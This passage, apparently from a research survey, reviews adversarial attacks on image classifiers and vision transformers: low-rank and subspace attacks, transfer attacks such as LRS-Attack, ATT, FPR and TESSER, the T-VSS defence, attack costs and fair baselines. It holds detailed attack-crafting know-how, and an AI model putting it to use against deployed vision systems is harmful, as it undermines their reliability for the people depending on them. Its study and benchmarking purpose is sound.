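1. Compute features for the image and its 63 altered views, and keep the fewest singular directions that hold 90% of the squared length of the differences.
2. Weight each view by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours among the other views.
3. Add the same shift V_mα to every view, where V_m holds the m selected directions, and take one step on α that makes the predictions more certain.
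4. Average the predictions using the weights from step 2.

On attacked images from eight specialised datasets, m averaged 1.8 for ViT-B/16 and 2.2 for the larger ViT-L/14. The defence computes the 64 sets of features once and then adjusts only those few coefficients, so it does not have to backpropagate through the encoder.

On the same datasets, ViT-B/16 without a defence classified none of the attacked images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. T-VSS raised accuracy on attacked images to 45.8%, compared with 42.9% for the best competing defence. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 61.4% to 60.4%. With ViT-L/14, T-VSS reached 53.8% on attacked images, compared with 51.6% for the best competing defence. Most of the recovery comes from using many views. On ViT-B/16, a plain average over views reached 31.8% and the weighted average reached 38.4%. Adding the subspace correction raised accuracy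 by another 7.4 points.

Jang and colleagues ran the random-direction control that SSGRA lacks. Replacing the selected directions with the same number of random ones reduced accuracy on ViT-B/16 from 45.8% to 38.2%, so the entire benefit of the shift comes from the choice of directions. They also measured captured energy, using the gradient of the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The selected directions captured 17.3% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 0.35% for random ones. By the √ρ rule, a shift restricted to the selected directions could achieve about 42% of the full gain, compared with 6% for random directions.

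In another ablation, keeping all the directions lowered accuracy to 38.5%. Jang and colleagues take this as support for a compact subspace, but the full-rank version may fail because its step is too long. The first step of their optimiser, AdamW, moves every coefficient by about the learning rate, 0.1, whatever the size of its gradient. The resulting shift has a length of about 0.14 with two directions and 0.79 with 63, compared with a feature length of 1.

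The correction also does little to restore the original feature, even though it improves classification. On ViT-B/16, the attack left the image's feature with an average cosine similarity of only 0.347 to its clean value, and T-VSS raised this to 0.374.

All of these accuracy figures were measured against an attacker who does not know about the defence. Jang and colleagues also tested one who differentiates through the random views and the correction step. Accuracy on ViT-B/16 then fell from 50.6% to 4.0% on the flower dataset Flower102 and from 37.4% to 7.2% on the texture dataset DTD. The attacker estimated each gradient from a single random set of views, so averaging over several sets might lower these figures further. ResNet-50 kept 40.1% accuracy on Flower102 and 26.7% on DTD, but its standard tests use a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

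PGD pushes features away from the true class, so if the attacker is unaware of the defence, the direction in which altered views move back can reveal that class. This would explain why DBD, a rival defence that estimates a single direction from altered views, correctly classified 98.8% of attacked Caltech101 images with ViT-B/32 but only 90.4% of clean ones. T-VSS reached 76.6% on the same attacked images. On an adversarially trained version of the encoder, DBD fell to 60.9% and T-VSS to 62.4%, although Jang and colleagues had not retuned DBD for that encoder.

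## Low-rank features and attacks that transfer between models

An attacker who can neither access the victim's encoder nor query the victim can still craft an adversarial image on a surrogate model and submit it to the victim. The perturbation transfers if the victim also errs. Query attacks guided by surrogate gradients can use the victim's responses to correct errors in those gradients, but transfer attacks have no such feedback, so any change to the image that works only on the surrogate wastes part of the perturbation budget.

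### Overfitting to the surrogate

Restricting an attack to the gradient component that two models share can improve transfer while weakening the attack on the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's and victim's gradients both have length 1 and share a component c, which accounts for a fraction ρ of each gradient's squared length. The remaining parts are private to each model and perpendicular to each other. An ℓ2 step along the surrogate's gradient then achieves a fraction ρ of the maximum gain on the victim, while a step of the same size along c achieves √ρ. With ρ = 0.25, removing the private part doubles the gain on the victim, from 25% to 50% of the maximum, and halves the gain on the surrogate.

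The attacker doesn't know which part is shared and has to guess with some filter. If the filter keeps a share a of the energy in c and a share b of the energy in the private part, and leaves the parts perpendicular, the cosine between the filtered gradient and the victim's is

aρ / √( aρ + b(1 − ρ) ).

A low-rank filter helps only if it keeps a much larger fraction of the shared part than of the private part. With ρ = 0.25, a filter that keeps half of each part lowers the cosine from 0.25 to 0.18. Keeping 60% of the shared part and 30% of the private part still lowers it slightly, to 0.245, while keeping 60% and 10% raises it to 0.32.

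Several groups have found signs that attacks transfer less well when they rely on parts of the surrogate that other models don't share. *RaPA* (2025), which studies targeted attacks from a single surrogate, reports that the perturbations made by existing methods rely heavily on a tiny subset of the surrogate's parameters. A victim model with no equivalent parameters is unlikely to make the same mistake. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) attributes overfitting to plain iterative optimisation, which keeps adjusting the perturbation to one model. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (2025) argues that a perturbation has to work despite differences in models' decision boundaries and internal features. It simulates the first difference by perturbing the surrogate's weights and the second by randomly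 blending clean and attacked features.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, removed randomly chosen attention blocks from the surrogate while attacking it with a momentum version of PGD. Removing a few blocks improved transfer, averaged over 13 victim models and five runs, but removing too many harmed it.

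### The top component of a feature map

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature*, looked for the shared part in a middle layer of a convolutional surrogate. They arrange the layer's output as a matrix X with one row per channel and one column per image position, and apply SVD. The attack keeps only the strongest component,

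Z = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

and sends both X and Z through the remaining layers. This gives two sets of logits, z_X and z_Z, which it mixes:

z = βz_X + (1 − β)z_Z.

The attacker then raises the cross-entropy loss of z by ordinary sign steps on the pixels, within an ℓ∞ budget.

Weng and colleagues had two reasons to expect the strongest component to transfer. First, research on domain adaptation, which fits a classifier to a new kind of image, had found that feature directions with large singular values contribute most to generalisation. Second, Eigen-CAM, a visualisation method, projects a convolutional layer's features onto their strongest direction, and the resulting map reliably outlines the main object.

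Neither finding compares the directions of two networks, but Eigen-CAM comes closer because v₁ is a pattern over image positions, which can be similar in two networks that detect a dog in the same place. The vector u₁ is harder to compare because it is a mixture of channels, and a channel in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. If a second network's features were the first network's features rotated across channels, u₁ would change, but v₁ and every singular value would stay the same.

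The rank-one feature has the same mixture of channels at every position, in varying amounts, so it can locate an object but can't represent ears and paws activating different channels. If a layer's features follow a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, u₁ and v₁ can also be chosen without negative entries, and Z is close to a scaled average of the activations. Transformer tokens have entries of both signs, so Z is not necessarily an object map for them.

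Despite the decomposition, the attack excludes no directions. Let G_X and G_Z be the gradients that reach X and Z through the later layers, before weighting by β. If the attacker treats u₁ as fixed, the combined gradient at the chosen layer is

βG_X + (1 − β)u₁u₁ᵀG_Z.

The second term has rank one, but the first is unrestricted. The earlier layers turn the sum into a pixel gradient that can have any matrix rank. The attack gives extra weight to one feature direction but can still use the others.

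Weng and colleagues tested the method on ordinary convolutional networks and on defences, not on transformers. In one example, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the SVD version moved the Eigen-CAM maps of ResNet-152 and VGG-16 away from the object and towards the same unimportant region. This fits their explanation, but one chosen image isn't enough to establish it.

### LRS-Attack: low-rank and sparse parts

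In *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need*, Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise SVD-based attacks for relying on one layer and one gradient path. Their LRS-Attack splits features into a low-rank part, meant to capture meaning spread across the image, and a sparse part, meant to capture local details.

The standard form of this split minimises the squared length of X − L − S while limiting the rank of L and the number of non-zero entries in S. According to Pu and colleagues, the attack alternates between updating S and updating L. It holds L fixed and finds S by hard thresholding, which keeps the largest entries of X − L and sets the others to zero. It then fits L to X − S, holding S fixed.

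Adding a sparse part S to the low-rank part L can keep a local spike from distorting the global pattern. For example, let X be a 3 by 3 matrix of twos, except for an 8 in the top left corner. With SVD alone, the strongest component has about 7.5 in that corner, 2.7 in the rest of its row and column, and 1.0 in the other four places, so the spike distorts the pattern everywhere. If S can have one nonzero entry, L can be all twos and S a single 6 in the corner. A solver that starts from L = 0 sets that entry to 8, then 6.8, then 6.4, and approaches 6.

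Fitting L with an exact SVD would be slow, because the attack needs a new decomposition for every image at every step. Pu and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the problem as a regularised factorisation. In the usual version, L = FHᵀ, where F and H have r columns each, and the solver minimises

‖X − S − FHᵀ‖² + μ( ‖F‖² + ‖H‖² ).

With H fixed, the best F is (X − S)H(HᵀH + μI)⁻¹, and the update for H has the same form. Each update inverts only an r-by-r matrix. For a ViT-Base layer with 197 tokens of 768 numbers and r = 10, the main product in each update takes about 1.5 million multiplications, while a full SVD takes on the order of a hundred million. The penalty subtracts μ from each singular value that the solver keeps, which may be why Pu and colleagues also rescale the decomposition.

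The "warm-started" solver presumably begins with the factors from the previous attack step. In a ten-step attack, each step typically changes a pixel value by a tenth of the budget. The strongest feature directions should therefore move only slightly between steps, and a few updates may be enough to follow them.

Shallow layers use only the sparse part of the features, middle layers use both parts, and deep layers use only the low-rank part. Pu and colleagues call these three treatments "experts", although they are decompositions within one surrogate, not separate networks. The attack runs each set of simplified features through the remaining layers to produce its own logits, then fuses the logits into one output. This extends the two-way mixture of 2023.

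The additional branches add running time however fast the solver is. In a 12-layer transformer with one branch after each of layers 3, 6 and 9, the branches add 9, 6 and 3 layer passes to the usual 12. The total is 30, or 2.5 times the work per step, not counting any decomposition. A single branch after layer 6 would bring the total to 18. A fair comparison of success rates would therefore give the other attacks the same running time, for example by averaging their gradients over more copies of the image.

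The ImageNet experiments use three convolutional surrogates (Inception-v3, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and three transformer surrogates (ViT-B, DeiT-B and CaiT-S). Pu and colleagues claim consistently better transfer than existing attacks to victims of both kinds, including defended ones. Their abstract gives no success rates, so it supports an improvement in transfer but doesn't show how large it is.

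They also compare the surrogates' features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar features in one model also have similar features in the other. This tests the assumption of shared directions more directly than Eigen-CAM does. But linear CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their squared singular values, so a high score mostly reflects agreement between the strongest directions and depends very little on the weak ones. CKA also doesn't measure whether a perturbation along a shared direction changes the prediction, which depends on the loss, as in the toy Jacobian example.

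### Editing gradients inside the surrogate

Another group of attacks modifies backpropagation through a transformer surrogate at each step, without using SVD. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed Jacobian of each module in turn, so shrinking one token's gradient in a deep layer changes the gradient that reaches the pixels. The resulting direction is generally not the exact gradient of any loss. Attention-corruption attacks instead change the objective and follow its exact gradient.

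Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, call their method adaptive token tuning (ATT). It builds on token gradient regularisation (TGR), an earlier attack that sets the largest token gradients in each module to zero. Ming and colleagues argue that those gradients often belong to important features, so ATT shrinks them instead. It multiplies the largest one by

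γ + λ( 1 − √(Φ_l / Φ_{l+1}) ),

where Φ_l is the variance of the token gradients in layer l and Φ_{l+1} is the variance in the next layer, which backpropagation reaches first. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the factor is 0.5 when the variances are equal and 0.3 when layer l has four times the variance of the next. In attention modules, ATT also shrinks the gradients in the same row and column as the largest one.

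ATT also cuts the gradient through the attention module in deep layers, while keeping the gradients of the query, key and value embeddings and of the feed-forward networks. At each step it leaves out some patches of the perturbation, and it leaves out more as the attack goes on. It is more likely to leave out patches that matter little to the surrogate's prediction.

Lovisotto and colleagues found that little of a head's gradient flows through the attention weights. This seems to weaken the case for cutting attention gradients, since removing such a small part should hardly change the perturbation direction. However, they measured only early layers, and the attention weights may carry more of the gradient in the deep layers, where ATT cuts it. If they don't, ATT's other changes must account for most of its gain.

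Ren and colleagues edit the forward pass instead. In selected layers, their method, forward propagation refinement (FPR), replaces the attention map A with

A′ = softmax( A ⊙ M ),

where each entry of M is a random number between 1 − d and 1 + d. They describe this as a moderate alternative to removing attention blocks. At the setting they chose for ViT-B, d = 25, the printed formula is drastic. If a row of A spreads its weight evenly over 197 tokens, every entry of A ⊙ M lies between −0.13 and 0.14, and the second softmax returns weights within about 15% of uniform. Only a token with an original weight above roughly 0.2 can end up with more than half of its row, and then only if it draws a large enough number. Rows without such a peak lose nearly all the information about which tokens mattered.

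Ren and colleagues also argue that the edit weakens the gradient through attention, because large random factors push the new weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax derivative vanishes. For an evenly spread row, the gradient does shrink to about 7% of its size on average, but the cause is that all 197 weights are small and nearly equal.

The second half of FPR averages each block's output over attack steps. For ViT-B, the current step's output has weight 0.8, the previous step's 0.24 and the one before that 0.072. This steadies the features the way momentum steadies the gradient.

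Like ATT, *TESSER* cuts attention gradients in deep layers. It also reweights each token's gradient by the length of the token's feature vector, with longer vectors treated as more important. The stated aim is to preserve the gradients of important tokens and suppress the rest. The printed factor is γ + λ(1 − α̂), where α̂ runs from 0 for the shortest vector to 1 for the longest. If λ is positive, the most important token gets the smallest factor, which contradicts the stated aim. Either the formula has a sign error, or the attack does damp the strongest tokens, as ATT tends to.

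*TESSER* also blurs the attacked image slightly at every step, so fine pixel patterns affect the surrogate less and the optimiser gains less from adding them. The blur uses a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of half a pixel, which reduces a one-pixel checkerboard to about a third of its strength. The paper reports 12% less high-frequency energy in the perturbations.

| Attack | Measured against | Reported gain in success rate |
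|---|---|---|
| ATT, from Ming and colleagues | Earlier transfer attacks | 10.1% on average: 4.9% on transformers and 12.8% on convolutional networks |
| FPR, from Ren and colleagues | Three attacks that edit only the backward pass, including TGR | Up to 7.0% on average over 13 models |
| *TESSER* | ATT | Up to 10.9% on convolutional networks and 7.2% on transformers |

These gains can't be added together or ranked. *TESSER* compares its own attack directly with ATT, using an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, ten steps and the same 1,000 images. FPR's main comparison leaves out ATT and uses a different set of victims from *TESSER*'s. Its surrogates include DeiT-B and PiT-T, where *TESSER* uses Visformer-S and PiT-B. Ren and colleagues also tuned the edited layers and three other settings separately for each surrogate, so an attacker with a new surrogate would have to repeat that search to expect similar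 results.

### Low rank or any regularisation

Three methods report better transfer without looking for low-rank features, which suggests that transfer does not require them. *RaPA* prunes random parameters at every step, ATT damps gradients, and *TESSER* adds a blur. All three stop the attack from using every detail of the surrogate. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also reports gains on transformers and vision-language models by exploiting computations that a vision transformer can do without.

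The gradient model from the start of this section explains how random edits could do the job. Suppose the attacker averages the gradients of N altered copies of the surrogate, and the copies keep the shared part c but have independent private parts. The cosine with the victim's gradient becomes

ρ / √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/N ).

With ρ = 0.25 and ten copies, it rises from 0.25 to 0.44, close to the 0.5 that a perfect filter would reach. Real copies of one surrogate have much of their private part in common, so the true improvement would be smaller. But the calculation does not assume that anything has low rank.

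FPR fits both explanations. A nearly uniform attention map is nearly rank-one, so FPR's success could count as evidence for the low-rank explanation. But the same edit also adds randomness and weakens the attention gradient, and the overall result does not separate the three effects.

LRS-Attack's design also counts against the simplest form of the low-rank claim, because in shallow layers it uses only the sparse part, which a low-rank approximation would tend to lose. Kuvshinova and colleagues credit sparsity with making their universal perturbations transfer between architectures. This evidence is only loosely related, since they mean sparsity in which pixels change, not in which features the attack keeps.

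Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, strengthen features that vision transformers have in common and suppress gradients specific to the surrogate, without equating the shared features with low-rank ones. *Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution* (2025) presents a defence that splits attacked images into singular-value features and optimises weights to suppress the harmful ones. Because the weights are optimised, the defence does not require the harmful features to be the strongest.

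On this evidence, regularisation in general is the better-supported explanation, and low rank may or may not be better than other ways of regularising. Testing different ranks would not settle whether it is. Weng and colleagues tried keeping the top k components instead of one, but as k grows, Z approaches X and the fused logits approach the ordinary ones, so the attack reverts to its baseline. We would therefore expect a peak at k = 1 whether the dominant direction is special or any sufficiently different second branch helps.

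A better control would keep the second branch but change its input. The attacker could replace the top component with a random mixture of components of the same total energy, or with X after random dropout, and leave β and the number of passes unchanged. If attacks using the top component still transferred best, the advantage could be attributed to its direction. Researchers with access to both models can also compute the cosine between the surrogate's filtered gradient and the victim's gradient, which would show whether the filter removes more of the private part than of the shared part.

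## How the methods compare: rank, cost and strength against full gradients

The table sets out the main methods. The attention-corruption attacks are missing from it because they decompose nothing.

| Method | What it decomposes | How it uses the result | Attacker's access | Rank or dimension | Cost | Baseline beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRa-PGD, Savostianova and colleagues | The perturbation, written as two thin factors per channel | Caps the matrix rank of δ | White-box | 10–50% of full rank | Same passes as PGD | PGD, at equal nuclear norm (no victim identified as a transformer) |
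| RisingAttacK, Paniagua and colleagues | Jacobian of logit differences | Basis in which to solve for δ | White-box | Up to 6K for K target classes | 6K + 1 Jacobian rows per iteration | QuadAttacK, on perturbation length at most K (ViT-B, DeiT-B) |
| Sparse universal vector, Kuvshinova and colleagues | Hidden-layer Jacobians of 256 images | One δ for all images | White-box while fitting | 1 | A long search, then one addition per image | The dense vector of Khrulkov and Oseledets, which had a smaller budget (ViT-Base, DeiT-Base) |
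| CIVA | 600 PGD perturbations | Confines δ | White-box | 32 of 12,288 | 4,800 gradients in advance, then one per step | Per-frame PGD (recurrent agent, no transformer) |
| Gradient decoder, Liu and colleagues | Gradients of a reference model, using an autoencoder | Supplies the probes | Labels or scores | 14 × 14 grid, channels unstated | 9,000 gradients and masks, plus training | HopSkipJump, Sign-Opt and RamBoAttack without the decoder (ViT) |
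| SSGRA, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues | Weight matrices | Sets the objective | White-box | s weakest directions, s unstated | One SVD per matrix, then 1,000 full-gradient steps per image | Six attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, with smaller reported margins on LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 |
| LRS-Attack, *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need* | Feature maps of a surrogate | Adds branches to the loss | Surrogate only | Low-rank part plus sparse entries | Extra passes at every step | Earlier transfer attacks, according to its abstract (convolutional networks and transformers) |

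Only LoRa-PGD, CIVA and the universal vector exclude perturbations that PGD could use. RisingAttacK also works in a subspace, but that subspace contains the exact solution of its linearised problem. SSGRA and LRS-Attack do not restrict the direction of δ.

### Four rules for choosing the rank

An energy threshold keeps the fewest directions that hold a set share of the collected vectors' total squared length. CIVA uses 95%, and the T-VSS defence uses 90%. For a given number of directions, SVD rebuilds the collected vectors with the smallest total squared error, so this rule optimises reconstruction rather than the attack.

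When the decomposed matrix ignores the loss, the directions that capture most of its squared gains may not raise the loss. In the earlier example with J = diag(3, 1), the top direction holds 90% of the squared gains, so a 90% threshold keeps only that direction. If the loss is the second output, an attack restricted to that direction can't raise it.

Collecting loss gradients removes this problem, but the resulting subspace can still miss some images' gradients entirely. Suppose that 97 of 100 images have a unit gradient along one direction and the other three have a unit gradient along a second, perpendicular direction. A 95% energy threshold drops the second direction, so the subspace captures 97% of the energy on average but none for those three images. Gradients of unequal length make this worse, because a gradient ten times as long counts a hundred times as much. Images that the model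 classifies confidently tend to have short cross-entropy gradients, so a threshold on raw gradients can drop the gradient directions of the images that are hardest to attack.

A validation search tries several settings and keeps the one that does the most damage. Zhang and colleagues used one to choose the resolution of their probes, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used one to choose their layers. Validation search is the only one of the four rules that measures what the attacker cares about, but its result holds only for one model, one budget and one number of steps. The result is also noisy. With ten validation images and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. If five equally good settings were measured independently, the highest-scoring one would appear about 18 points better than it is. The attacker loses little by picking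 any of them, but a researcher who reports the highest score without testing on new images overstates the attack's success rate.

A fixed compression ratio makes memory use predictable. LoRa-PGD at 10% of full rank stores about a fifth as many numbers as the full perturbation at any image size. That ratio means rank 3 on CIFAR-10 and rank 22 on ImageNet, but there is no evidence that the number of useful patterns grows in proportion to the image's width. Liu and colleagues' decoder also compresses every gradient by a fixed ratio.

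A black-box attacker should choose the subspace dimension k according to the number of queries available. With N independent probes, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is roughly ρN/(N + k), where ρ is the fraction of the gradient's energy that the subspace captures. Enlarging the subspace raises both ρ and k, so the best dimension depends on N. The values of ρ in this table are assumed.

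| Dimension k | Captured energy ρ | Squared cosine, 100 probes | Squared cosine, 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.227 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

With 100 probes, the smallest subspace is ten times better than the largest, but with 10,000 probes the largest is better. Liu and colleagues set HopSkipJump to 100 probes in its first iteration and 50 afterwards. Under the query rule, their PCA control would have had far fewer than 9,024 dimensions, unless the leading components matched the victim model poorly.

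### Memory, passes, queries and preparation

"Efficient" can mean four different things in this literature, and a method often saves one cost by raising another.

An attack uses memory for the perturbation, the network's intermediate values and the subspace. LoRa-PGD shrinks only the perturbation, usually the smallest of the three. A stored basis for the subspace can be much larger. The 9,024 principal components in Liu and colleagues' control hold 150,528 numbers each, or 5.4 GB at four bytes per number, whereas CIVA's 32 directions for a small image take 1.6 MB.

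Passes through the model take up most of the running time of white-box attacks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) relates computing one input gradient to a single round of power iteration on the Jacobian. Finding the dominant singular vector generally takes several rounds. The paper also reports that the perturbations from iterative attacks align strongly with that vector. Its experiments predate vision transformers, but if the alignment holds for them too, an attacker who computes the top singular vector is spending computation on a direction that PGD tends to find anyway.

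Computations on the perturbation itself take up a smaller share of an attack's running time as the attacked model grows. In Savostianova and colleagues' timings, PGD followed by SVD truncation takes 4.4 times as long as PGD alone on ResNet-50, but only 1.2 times as long on the much slower Liu2023 model. LoRa-PGD's main speed advantage is that it avoids the SVD, so this advantage is smallest on large models.

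The number of queries to the victim model matters only for black-box attackers. A decoder adds no queries because it runs on the attacker's own machine. Liu and colleagues' tests allowed generous limits of 10,000 queries for Bandits and 20,000 for RamBoAttack. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries cares about the accuracy curve at low query counts, not the final perturbation length.

The last difference is in one-time preparation, which LoRa-PGD and RisingAttacK don't need. For the decoder, the attacker can save computation by making the saliency masks with GradCAM. On the ViT, HopSkipJump's median perturbation length was 1.07 with GradCAM, LIME or SHAP masks and 1.12 with integrated gradients. GradCAM takes one forward and one backward pass per image, while LIME and SHAP usually run the model on many altered copies, so there is no reason to use them instead.

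### When preparation pays for itself

Preparation pays for itself after

n = P / (c₀ − c₁)

images, where P is its cost, c₀ is the cost of attacking one image without it and c₁ is the cost with it. All three must be in the same unit, and both attacks must reach the same result, for example the same success rate at the same budget. If c₁ is not lower than c₀, the preparation never pays.

Suppose that collecting gradients and training a decoder costs $20 in computing time, and that queries to the victim model cost $1 per 1,000. If HopSkipJump needs 10,000 queries per image without the decoder and 5,000 with it, the decoder saves $5 per image and the attacker breaks even after four images.

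The decoder needs more images to break even if the alternative is better than plain HopSkipJump. Suppose that probes made by enlarging small patterns, which need no preparation, take 6,000 queries. The decoder then saves only $1 per image and breaks even after 20 images. All of these numbers are assumed.

For universal perturbations, c₁ is almost zero but P can be very large. Kuvshinova and colleagues' search took 765 GPU hours for nine models, or 85 per model. Savostianova and colleagues' ten-step PGD took 7.2 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50. On equally fast hardware, it could attack about 43 million images individually in 85 hours. Most of the universal search's hours went on trying settings, so an attacker who already knew good ones would need far fewer. An attacker can also prepare a universal perturbation before seeing the image, an advantage the formula leaves out.

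CIVA, by contrast, saves no passes per frame, so it never makes up for the 4,800 gradients it computes in preparation. The only reason to use it would be that it does more damage.

### Why a confined search can win

Let S be the set of all perturbations within the budget, and let S_V be those that also lie in a subspace V. Every member of S_V belongs to S, so

max over S_V of L(x + δ) ≤ max over S of L(x + δ).

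The best perturbation within a subspace can match the best unrestricted one but cannot beat it, because the restriction only removes candidates. The same is true of a cap on matrix rank. This holds for any model, including transformers, and at any budget, provided the loss, norm and budget are the same in both cases.

The inequality holds for the best perturbations, but PGD may not find the best one. An example is the two-pixel loss L(δ) = δ₂ − 50(δ₁ + 0.1)², with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and ten steps of length 0.2. At δ = 0 the gradient is (−10, 1), so the first step is almost entirely along δ₁ and overshoots the best value, δ₁ = −0.1. Later steps zigzag across that value. After ten steps δ₂ has reached only about 0.2, and the loss has risen from −0.5 to −0.3. A search confined to δ₂ raises the loss to 1.5 in ten steps of the same length.

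The full-gradient attack loses here only because it uses a poor step size and stops early. With a few hundred steps of 0.01, it settles at δ₁ = −0.1 and brings the loss close to 2, which the subspace attack can never reach. But in an evaluation that allowed both attacks ten steps of 0.2, the subspace attack would clearly win.

PGD can also get stuck when the gradient leads it to a low peak in the loss near the starting point and a higher peak lies further away. Searching in a subspace that excludes the low peak may lead to the higher one. The usual remedy is to restart from random points. If a single start succeeds on an image with probability 0.3, five independent starts succeed with probability 0.83.

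LoRa-PGD narrowly beat PGD on the standard CIFAR-10 model, at half rank and equal ℓ2 length. Every perturbation available to LoRa-PGD was also available to PGD, so PGD must have searched less effectively. A bad starting point is a less likely cause than the step size, because Savostianova and colleagues report that changing the initialisation did not affect PGD's results. In their printed formula for PGD, each step is as long as the entire perturbation budget. If the experiments used that formula, PGD could not make fine adjustments.

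A third reason an attack can do worse is that the loss it optimises is a poor proxy for the measured result. SSGRA and the cross-entropy attack search the same set of images, so SSGRA's lead on Qwen2.5-VL comes from its objective and optimisation. A poor proxy also partly explains CIVA's lead over per-frame PGD, since both attacks lower the critic's prediction for the current frame but are scored on the reward over a whole episode. Transfer attacks are an extreme case because they raise the surrogate's loss, while their score depends on the victim's.

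A researcher can separate these causes by running the full-gradient attack from the solution found in the subspace and keeping the best point. If the loss rises further, the subspace provided a good starting point but limited further progress. If the loss barely changes, even with a smaller step, the subspace attack has found a point that is at least locally hard to improve. If the loss rises but the score gets worse, the loss is a poor proxy for the score.

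### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same norm, the same budget in that norm, the same number of restarts and the same query limit. It also gives them the same compute, measured in passes or seconds rather than iterations, because an iteration of one attack can require far more compute than an iteration of another. Each attack must have its own tuned step size, and the comparison must count the compute used for preparation.

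The baseline also has to be strong. AutoAttack is the standard choice for white-box attacks on classifiers. The researcher sets only the norm and the perturbation budget, and AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which reduces its step size when progress stalls. One version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor. The ratio is useful for confident models because their cross-entropy gradients can be tiny. If the correct logit of a two-class model leads by 20, the gradient with respect to the logits is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, small enough for rounding errors to distort. The third attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores, not its gradients.

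Weak baselines can be very misleading. On CIFAR-10, most of the apparent benefit of Hu and colleagues' singular-value penalty disappeared when they replaced two-step PGD with AutoAttack. But AutoAttack uses far more compute than a ten-step attack, so it measures how strong a perturbation can be, not how quickly an attacker can find one. To test a claim about speed, it is better to plot attack success against the number of passes through the model, with PGD given 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

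Judged by these conditions, the main papers all fall short somewhere.

| Method | Same norm and budget | Same compute | What the comparison lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRa-PGD | Yes in ℓ2; under the nuclear norm, PGD optimised for ℓ2 | Yes, ten steps and nearly equal time | Longer runs, restarts, AutoAttack |
| RisingAttacK | No fixed budget; average length of successes | Equal iterations, unequal time | Equal time, targeted PGD at K = 1 |
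| Gradient decoder | Yes | Same attack settings, preparation uncounted | A baseline that also has the reference model |
| SSGRA | Yes | Equal steps, unequal FLOPs | Equal tuning, a random subspace |
| CIVA | Yes | Equal steps per frame | Full-pixel PGD that also continues from the previous frame |

The closest to a controlled test is the set of ℓ2 experiments with LoRa-PGD, where it performs worse than PGD on every robust model. Papers on the other methods report larger advantages, but from less controlled comparisons. This is a reason to discount those advantages, though it doesn't prove them false.

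Liu and colleagues gave the modified and unmodified attacks the same parameters, which isolates the effect of the decoder, but they left out a relevant baseline. An attacker who has the decoder also has the reference model, DenseNet-121, and could use it to craft a transfer perturbation without any queries, then start HopSkipJump from there. Without this comparison, the published results do not show that training a decoder is the best use of a reference model.

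Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose the range of budgets by a grid search, setting the upper limit where the differences between attacks became pronounced. This is a reasonable way to show that a difference exists, but the size of the largest gains then depends partly on the chosen range. AutoAttack could not be applied directly to their task because it needs class scores and their models generate text. The nearest equivalent would combine several losses, adaptive steps and restarts, and keep the worst answer for each image.

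Kuvshinova and colleagues also compared their universal vector with one found by stochastic gradient descent. They attribute the poor results of gradient descent to having too few images, since it needs more images than there are classes (over 1,000 on ImageNet), while their method needs only 256. The comparison supports using their method when few images are available, but it doesn't show which method is stronger when both have enough.

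### Baselines for transfer attacks

An attack that fits one model closely may do little to another, so AutoAttack is unsuitable for measuring transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them category by category under common settings. Their main tests use a convolutional ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks. The victim models include four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The averages in the last column are calculated from the individual figures for those four.

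| Attack | Success on the surrogate (%) | Average success on four transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 16.0 |
| I-FGSM, repeated sign steps | 99.6 | 12.3 |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4 | 13.8 |
| AI-FGTM | 99.7 | 21.4 |
| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 99.9 | 22.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | 100.0 | 44.4 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 63.0 |

I-FGSM, which is PGD without a random start, almost always fools the surrogate but transfers worse than a single-step attack. Two of the more elaborate attacks, VA-I-FGSM and AI-FGTM, do worse on the transformers than plain momentum. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that some earlier papers may have made unfair comparisons. A low-rank attack with 25% success on these transformers would have double I-FGSM's success rate and slightly more than momentum's, but well under half of GRA's.

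Even this audit gives attacks the same number of iterations, not the same number of passes through the model. EMI-FGSM averages the gradients at several points in each iteration, so its ten iterations take several times as much computation as ten of MI-FGSM. LRS-Attack's extra branches also add computation, and its poster compares success rate against running time, which is the right test. The audit also excludes combinations of attacks from different categories. A low-rank branch changes the loss, while EMI-FGSM changes how the attacker computes the gradient, so the two could work together. The branch is worth its extra computation only if it still improves a gradient method as strong as EMI-FGSM.
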